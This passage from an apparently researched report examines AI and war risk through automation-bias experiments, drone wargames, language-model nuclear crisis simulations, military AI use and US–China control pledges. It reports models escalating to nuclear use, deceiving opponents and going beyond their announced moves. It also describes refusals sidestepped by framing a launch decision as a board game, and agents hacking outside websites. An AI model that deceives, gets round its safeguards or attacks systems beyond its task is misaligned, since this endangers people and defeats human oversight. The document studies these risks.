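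Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation missed, and to follow its wrong directions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong directions, but no less likely to miss problems. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays, that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so an officer's account of a false alarm may not show how much the machine influenced the decision.

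### Advice about an unidentified aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the subject in a military setting, with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied who gave the advice, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

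The researchers expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, and the results fit that expectation. The estimated chance that someone changed their answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The differences are small, and the statistical models account for at most about 2% of the variation in whether people switched.

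Switching can be reasonable, since about half of the advice was right. In the practice rounds, the average person identified only 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Switching therefore measures how much people rely on AI, and only the unjustified part of that reliance is automation bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring the unjustified part. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, on the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the survey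 group 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had finished its testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets did better, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Other possible explanations are that West Point selects its students and that the public took the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. If training is the reason, armed forces can reduce this danger. However, the earlier flight experiments suggest that errors of omission, which the aircraft task didn't measure, would be harder to prevent through training.

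People may also trust machines too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a person's first answer and there was nothing to change. They count 1,592 rounds for the public, which is about the number of easier rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice.

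Even a precise measurement of automation bias wouldn't show whether it makes war more likely, because that depends on which mistakes the machine makes. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted software that had wrongly identified friendly aircraft as missiles. But in 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, by Kahn and colleagues' account, rejected the computer's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, so more trust in the computer would have saved the passengers. In a crisis, automation bias is dangerous mainly if AI exaggerates threats more than the people using it would.

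Identifying an aircraft is also a job for fairly junior personnel. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect AI to influence decisions about whether to go to war, for instance by predicting what an adversary will do or what an attack would achieve. Leaders would usually have more than ten seconds to question such a prediction, but they would have no picture to check it against.

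### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) used a series of wargames to test whether having people on board explains such differences in response.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team played staff officers at an American air operations centre. They had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of an American ally. The aircraft was a drone for four of the teams, while for the other three it carried a crew of four, all of whom died.

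All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, a show of force, or fighter escorts for later flights. One of them concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator," the type of drone. Most teams in both groups worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation. But all three crew teams also wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to attack again, which none of the drone teams did. Two crew teams would have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

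Lin-Greenberg says his sample is too small for statistical inference, but random assignment makes a simple calculation possible. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have ordered strikes anyway, the chance that those would be the three that lost a crew is one in 35, or about 3%. This is fairly good evidence that losing a drone made these players more restrained.

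Four games are too few to show how much more. Even if 53% of all such teams would order a strike after losing a drone, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no strikes in four games.

In the games, Americans died only when the aircraft was crewed, so the effect of losing a crewed aircraft could not be separated from the effect of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

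Drones may offset this restraint by causing more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. For example, if losing a drone is a quarter as likely to lead to a strike as losing a crewed aircraft, but five times as many drones are shot down as crewed aircraft would have been, there will be 25% more strikes. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg predicted that conflicts would be more frequent but generally less intense.

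The restraint could also disappear in the most serious crises. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes players who had to choose between a crewed bomber and a similar uncrewed one. Some picked the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both. If leaders do the same when they most want a rival to take them seriously, they will put crews at risk when a death would be most dangerous.

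### Machine speed and nuclear command

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about systems that make decisions, unlike the drones in Lin-Greenberg's games. Yuna Wong, one of the researchers, explained the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had autonomous weapons.

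The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve, which suggests that a government might give machines more freedom in a crisis even if it understood the danger. Wong and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring. But the fighting in the game killed people, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". Deaths had a similar effect on Lin-Greenberg's players.

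RAND's game shows how autonomous weapons might start a fight that nobody wanted. It isn't good evidence of how likely this is, because there was no matching game without AI, and the machines' behaviour presumably depended on the game designers' assumptions.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used far more players, 580, to study cyber weapons aimed at nuclear command. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), they compared teams that faced the same crisis but differed in whether they could hack the enemy's nuclear command network and whether their own was vulnerable. Teams with vulnerable networks felt no immediate pressure to use nuclear weapons first, which is evidence against the simplest version of the fear that a state will fire its weapons before it loses the ability to.

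Teams that could hack the enemy posed the greater danger. They tended to be overconfident in this ability and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerability was less directly dangerous, making teams more inclined to automate launches or let subordinates order them. Horowitz's theory predicts the same of states that doubt they could retaliate.

These games varied hacking tools rather than AI itself, but AI that is good at finding software flaws could give states more such tools. Most theory about tracking missiles and submarines concerns what the threatened side might do out of fear. If the pattern in these games also holds for tracking, the side with the new capability may be at least as dangerous as the threatened side.

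### From a game to a war

Machine speed and hacking tools led players to escalate, but they held back when they lost a drone instead of a crew. Other changes, such as having cadets take advice from an AI instead of a human, had no clear effect. Nobody can combine these results into a net effect, because they concern different decisions and we don't know how often each will arise in a real crisis.

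It is also uncertain whether players decide as real leaders would. Lin-Greenberg's players had military training, but a president also thinks about voters and allies, and may reject the staff's plan. All his teams represented the United States, and Chinese or Russian officers might react differently to the same loss.

Players may take risks in a wargame that they would avoid in a real crisis, because nobody dies if the game goes badly. Researchers also write the scenario, including many of the reasons for restraint or escalation. Lin-Greenberg invented a country, Katunia, so that officers could speak freely without revealing secrets, but deciding to bomb a missile site in an imaginary country is much easier than deciding to bomb one in China.

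These games also can't show whether a strike would have led to war, because nobody played Katunia and each game ended once the American team had chosen its response. Katunia might have retaliated or backed down. The teams that ordered strikes tried to limit casualties because they hoped to avoid a wider conflict.

Some of these faults distort comparisons less than predictions. If players are bolder in games than in real life, they will order too many strikes whether they lose a crew or a drone, but the difference between the two cases may still be roughly right. Repeating a game with many groups can therefore test a mechanism even if no single game closely resembles a real crisis. Lin-Greenberg's notetakers also recorded what the players said, so he could check whether they held back for the reasons his theory predicts.

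However, a fault cancels out only if it affects both groups equally. Players may care less about the deaths of an imaginary crew than those of a real one, in which case the games understate how much drones calm a crisis.

### A more decisive experiment

A better test would have people on both sides, preferably officers and former officials from the countries concerned, and would run for several rounds so that each side could respond to the other. Some pairs of teams would use the AI systems that armed forces plan to use, and others would have human staff doing the same work. False warnings would be about as common as they are in reality, whereas in the aircraft task about half the advice was wrong. The main outcome would be whether the two sides went to war.

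*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame in which 107 national security experts faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China, partly to compare their responses with those of language models. The researchers varied the accuracy of an autonomous weapon and the training of its crew. In the game, the weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Varying accuracy is useful because an experiment that compares only "AI" with "no AI" can't distinguish a fault of AI in general from a fault of one unreliable system.

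Running enough games would be difficult. If war broke out in 30% of games without AI and 50% of games with it, researchers would need about 90 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With four players on each side, that would take more than 1,400 people. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 games of each kind, and a rise from 10% to 12% nearly 4,000. Researchers can get more players by using students or online volunteers, but those players have less in common with the people who would make the real decisions.

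Even the largest of these experiments would begin with a crisis the researchers had written, so the experiment could measure how AI changes the chance that such a crisis ends in war. It could not measure how many crises AI will cause or prevent, or whether a government falling behind in AI will decide to attack while it still can.

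## Crisis simulations played by language models

Language models can play thousands of wargames quickly and cheaply, so some researchers hope to use them in place of human players. Others want to know what a model would advise a government to do in a crisis, which matters more for AI's effect on war.

### How a simulation works

Researchers tell a model which state it leads or advises, describe a crisis, and list the actions it can take, which may range from peace talks to nuclear war. The model writes some reasoning and picks an action. A program then works out the consequences and prompts the model for its next move. To measure how far each state escalated, researchers give each action a severity score, which may be hidden from the model.

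*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes in detail an early experiment that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. In each game, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated early, and none de-escalated over a game. They also tended to build up arms, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern.

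The scores ran from −2, for moves such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation, so it took 30 of the most peaceful moves to offset one nuclear escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

GPT-4-Base, the model that escalated most, was the only one not trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. This suggests that such training makes models more restrained, but the evidence is weak because only one model lacked it.

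*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies from 2024. Lamparth and colleagues ran the wargame between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, with national security experts. They found that models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers shifted with the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided.

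### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more elaborate game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

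On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

Payne counts nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The only game without nuclear use was one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear moves made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time, and 18% when they reached actual use. Payne described the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons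 in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in nuclear use less than 1% of the time. But the deadline may not be the cause, because Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game. The scenarios with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, either of which might make a player more aggressive. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two explanations.

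The models' written reasoning was often sophisticated. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in most of its more serious moves it went further than it had announced. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its nuclear attacks was "strictly limited to military targets". In one game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn.

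Some of the models' reasoning repeats their instructions. Payne reports that models facing a shift in power always argued for acting before the balance changed, and he counts this as support for the theory that such shifts cause wars. But in these games, the declining power's prompt included a warning that backing down would set off "a cascade of challenges globally", and Claude then wrote that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". This shows that a model can apply the theory when prompted, but it is not evidence that real governments behave that way.

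### What the rules encouraged

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that got far enough ahead won at once. A side that made a concession almost automatically lost territory. A state could also win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, because the game could end before its victim retaliated. Mutual destruction required both sides to launch on the same turn, whereas in a real war neither side could count on escaping retaliation.

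The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. One told players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", which amounts to telling them that second-strike capability doesn't exist.

Payne also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more severe, never a milder one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Two of these were accidents that turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into an attack on cities, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that Payne still described GPT-5.2 as willing to wage all-out nuclear war. The criticism is fair, although Payne explains the accidents elsewhere in the paper.

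The 95% figure is also easy to misread. It seems to count every step from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats, and it is the share of games with at least one such step. By the LessWrong critic's reading of Payne's data, even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11% of the time. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice has a 10% chance of being nuclear use, 96% of games that long will include at least one.

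The rules can't fully explain the results, since GPT-5.2 and Claude responded so differently to them. But they do make the overall rate of nuclear use a poor guide to what these models would advise in a crisis with ordinary incentives. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of models choosing military targets, warns that its own menu may similarly have encouraged aggression, because half of the 30 options were attacks.

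### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of running a game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country the model was advising and added sentences that increased the pressure. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

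In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

This seems to contradict Payne, partly because one result covers a single decision and the other covers many. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in a single answer is more likely to do so at some point in a long crisis. If it recommended nuclear use only 1% of the time, independently at each of the 31 choices in a game, 27% of games would still include at least one such recommendation.

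The models' answers on the benchmark were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, and a quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. When the prompt also mentioned a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM, with no significant difference for the other five models.

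A model that is cautious in a crisis may be less cooperative elsewhere. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet refused to cooperate in 69% of its answers on arms control. Some refusals may come from the format, which offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

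### Wording, language and the kind of test

The language a model reasons in can change its answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a rival without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while adding an instruction to write it in Japanese instead resulted in a rate of 37%.

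Five of the nine models launched in most runs, regardless of the language. GPT-5.2 was one of them, and its results across studies depend heavily on the test.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | A final move against a rival that can't retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | A long crisis between two nuclear powers | Every game |
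| Payne, without a deadline | A long crisis between two nuclear powers | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real nuclear-armed state | Less than 2% of answers |

The rates per game and per answer aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain such a wide range. How likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike depends on the situation and the rules of the simulation.

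Prompts and settings can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to write privately about ways to de-escalate before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the score by up to 48%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

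That conclusion is too strong for ten runs per setting on one small model. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean better advice, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether countries achieved their other aims. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to keep pushing. A very cautious adviser might keep a government from starting a war but also invite a challenge that leads to one.

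Compared with the models of 2024, those of 2026 explain themselves better, keep track of an opponent's reputation and sometimes deceive on purpose. It is harder to say whether they are more or less aggressive, because the later studies use different games. They are still inconsistent. For most of the models in the benchmark, asking again can change the decision, as Shrivastava found earlier.

### From a game to a war

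Concluding that AI raises the risk of war because models escalate in games means assuming that governments would consult models in a real crisis and that leaders would follow their advice. It also means assuming that models would behave in a real crisis as they do in games, and that human leaders in the same position would be more cautious than the models.

Some evidence supports the assumption that governments would consult models. Elbaum and Panter report that the American government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. This peacetime use makes it more likely that a government would consult them in a crisis, but doesn't establish that it would.

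There is much less evidence on whether leaders would follow the advice. Automation bias suggests that some might, but the experiments on it tested much smaller decisions. None of the simulations showed a leader a model's recommendation, and Jensen and colleagues list the effect on human decisions as a subject for future research. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, though a model could still influence which options those humans see. Inconsistent answers could weaken that influence if officials notice them and stop trusting the model, but they could also let an official keep asking until he gets the answer he wants.

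It is doubtful whether models would behave in a real crisis as they do in games. Touchent presented the decision to launch a nuclear strike as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked about it directly. A model that launches in a game might therefore decline to advise on a real launch. But it may stop refusing if an official rephrases the question, or if the armed forces have their own version of the model.

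Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between models provide data about models and very little about how people would handle a crisis. They suspect that models escalate because of their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The private discussions in which officials doubt their own threats rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but if models have learned an exaggerated picture of nuclear resolve, it may also affect the advice they give in real crises.

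The evidence that people would be more cautious than models is mixed. Lamparth's comparison with experts supports this claim, but only for older models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students escalated moderately, Gemini and Claude escalated more sharply, and ChatGPT stayed fairly stable. However, students aren't heads of government, and their game had only two rounds.

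Payne's models look far less cautious than real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but no leader has faced a crisis in which striking first was supposed to guarantee survival and the victim might never retaliate. The fairest comparison would have officers and former officials play his game under the same rules. If they also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the rules would be a more likely explanation for the result than the use of AI.

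This comparison between a model's advice and the advice it replaces matters most because it determines whether strikes become more or less likely. Suppose that in 100 crises a leader's human staff would recommend a strike in 20 and a model would recommend one in 30. If the leader follows the model in ten typical crises and the staff in the other 90, the expected number of strikes rises from 20 to 21. If the model would recommend a strike in only ten of the 100, the expected number falls to 19. How often leaders consult and follow models affects the size of the change but not its direction.

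Even then, fewer strikes would not necessarily mean fewer wars if rivals take advantage of restraint. An expert quoted in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* suggested that AI might strengthen deterrence by making threats more credible, in which case more threats would not necessarily lead to more wars. Payne's games offer little support for this, since nuclear moves usually led to further escalation, but both sides were played by models and his rules punished backing down.

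A government could also use AI only to restrain escalation. The LessWrong critic imagines a system that can object when people decide to escalate but can never propose escalation itself. Such a system would sometimes object when it shouldn't, and a leader could ignore it, but it would avoid the danger that these games illustrate.

### Why the games are still useful

These weaknesses matter much less if the aim is to find out what advice an untested model could give. Payne says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he worries that a model that seems restrained in one setting may behave very differently in another, as GPT-5.2 did. An official deciding whether to buy a system for crisis planning needs to know this even if the system will never control a weapon. An artificial scenario can be enough to reveal such a change, just as a crash test is useful although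 few real accidents look like it.

Jensen and colleagues also worry that a tool that keeps offering nuclear threats as an option could make them seem normal. A president might reject every one and still come to see them as a usual option. No experiment has tested this, but it could happen without anyone delegating a decision to the tool.

The games also show that a weak test could easily miss the problem. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one out of five answers to a question, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing it. Asking five times reduces that chance to 33%, and asking 20 times reduces it to about 1%. These figures cover only one wording of the question, in one language, with the model acting on behalf of one country.

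## Observed use of AI by the great powers

Simulations can show what a model would advise, but not which jobs governments give to AI. Observing what governments do can test several claims theorists make: that armed forces will use AI against nuclear weapons, automate their own launch procedures or trust machines too much, and that rivals will clash over advanced chips. By late 2026 there was some public evidence on each claim, though little of it came from confrontations between great powers.

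### AI in recent wars

For several years, the United States has used AI to look for targets. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, develops software that recognises vehicles, launchers and other objects in drone video and satellite images. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the command responsible for the strikes, said that such software had helped find targets and that people checked its suggestions. Her command had also tried a program that proposed which weapons to use and in what order to attack, and she said it often did worse than human staff.

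The command appears to have trusted AI roughly as much as was warranted. It relied on AI to recognise objects, where a person can check the picture, and was less impressed by AI's planning. But the militias it was bombing could not threaten the United States with a disarming strike, so the case shows little about how the same officers would use AI under that threat.

Russia and Ukraine have both fitted drones with software that steers them towards a target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that this could raise the share of attacks that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven. Cheap drones have mostly made it harder for either army to advance, which suggests they favour the defender on the ground.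 However, mines and artillery also make advancing harder, and nobody has worked out how much the software adds.

The episode most relevant to nuclear stability came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine launched more than a hundred small drones from trucks near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that AI took over when a drone lost contact with its pilot. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and that about ten of those were beyond repair.

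Russia's published doctrine allows for nuclear use if an attack on important military sites would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but Russia responded to the raid with conventional missiles and drones. That is some evidence that a state can lose part of its nuclear forces without panicking. However, bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of the Russian arsenal to find, and the raid left the silos and submarines untouched, so Russian leaders had no reason to think they could no longer retaliate. The raid also shows that a state without nuclear weapons can attack a great power's nuclear forces, which theories about two nuclear rivals leave out.

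Some of the most detailed testimony on how closely people supervise targeting software comes from Israel, which is not a great power. Intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. They said it was wrong about 10% of the time, and an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving it. Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, one person could approve 100 names in about 33 minutes, about ten of them wrong, even with a human involved in every decision.

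AI had an acknowledged part in one recent fight between two nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025, and Indian officers have since said that AI helped the army combine sensor data and assess threats. No public evidence shows whether AI influenced either government's decisions or affected the course of the fighting. Pakistan is also not a great power, though India is on 80,000 Hours' list of great powers.

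China has not fought a large war since 1979, so outsiders must rely on its purchases, exercises and military writings. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. This is evidence of what they want from AI, and it fits the theoretical worry about speed, but it doesn't show how Chinese officers would treat a machine's recommendation in a real war.

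### Nuclear command and early warning

There is no public evidence that the United States, Russia or China lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. American officials have been the most open about their plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never decide for them. Scharre and Depp found that nuclear operations had low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which suggests that even this supporting role has grown slowly.

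It is unknown whether Russia has added machine learning to Perimeter, the partly automated launch system it inherited from the Soviet Union. In October 2025 President Putin announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Such a weapon has to navigate by itself for much of its journey, but navigating doesn't require sophisticated AI and is a different task from deciding to attack. Russia presents Poseidon as a way past American missile defences, which fits Horowitz's expectation that states worried about their ability to retaliate will accept more automation. This is weak evidence for his theory, though, because Russia's interest in such weapons was one of the facts he set out to explain.

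The Pentagon reports that China is building the satellites and radars it would need for launch on warning. If China adopts that policy, errors in its warning system will become more dangerous, whether they come from AI or from older software. China has published very little about how the system distinguishes real attacks from false alarms.

Secrecy makes this lack of evidence less reassuring. The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in the mid-1980s, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a great power has already given AI a part in its launch procedure, and an 80% chance that such a step would have stayed secret so far. The absence of any report should lower that 10% estimate only to about 8%.

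### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have said more about what they won't do with AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the agreements of autumn 2026, described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China.

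Congress adopted a similar policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025, stating that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. A president can't withdraw this policy as he could his own statement, though a future Congress could repeal it. The provision is only a statement of policy, with no inspections or penalties.

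In November 2026 Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. They met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

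It is hard to tell how much the two presidents agreed on. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the commitment. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The phrase could refer to military AI or to the much broader worry that people will lose control of advanced systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of minimal safeguards but hadn't gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge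 of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

The missing definitions could matter a great deal. In an operation of 500 air strikes, a commander might approve the whole operation once, or a person might approve each strike. Both count as human involvement, but in the first case software could select all 500 targets. Going by the Israeli officers' account, even 500 separate approvals might add little scrutiny if each took 20 seconds.

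Still, the pledges are some evidence of restraint, though weak. They suggest that neither government thinks keeping the option of an automated nuclear launch is worth the political cost of refusing to rule it out. They are much weaker evidence that the risk of war has fallen, because both governments already had reasons to keep control of launch decisions. The pledges change the risk only if one of the governments would otherwise have automated those decisions, and outsiders can't tell whether either would have.

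### Chips: restriction and response

The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. According to Bessent in The Straits Times, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence in November 2026. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new measures also covered data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

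China has responded partly by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need, including gallium, germanium and rare earths, and partly by developing its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, and that Chinese chips were probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying the restrictions work, but the small number of orders suggests that buyers doubt American chips will remain available or care about more than performance.

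The restrictions may make war less likely by slowing the change in relative power that worries Washington, which would weaken its motive for preventive war. But they may also persuade Beijing that its position will get worse the longer it waits. If China succeeds in making its own chips, it will have less to lose from invading Taiwan, the effect Garfinkel pointed to, but also less to gain from controlling the factories there. So far both governments have pursued the dispute with licences, tariffs and mineral controls, which is little evidence of what either would do if it expected to fall behind permanently.

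The dispute also hasn't prevented talks on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept export controls out of the September discussions. This made it easier to agree on something, but it left one of the main quarrels over AI out of the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve such talks. If he is right, cooperation could become harder as that lead narrows.

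### Incidents that nobody planned

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into outside systems that their developers hadn't meant them to attack. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. So an AI system developed in one country can enter another government's computers without any government having ordered it.

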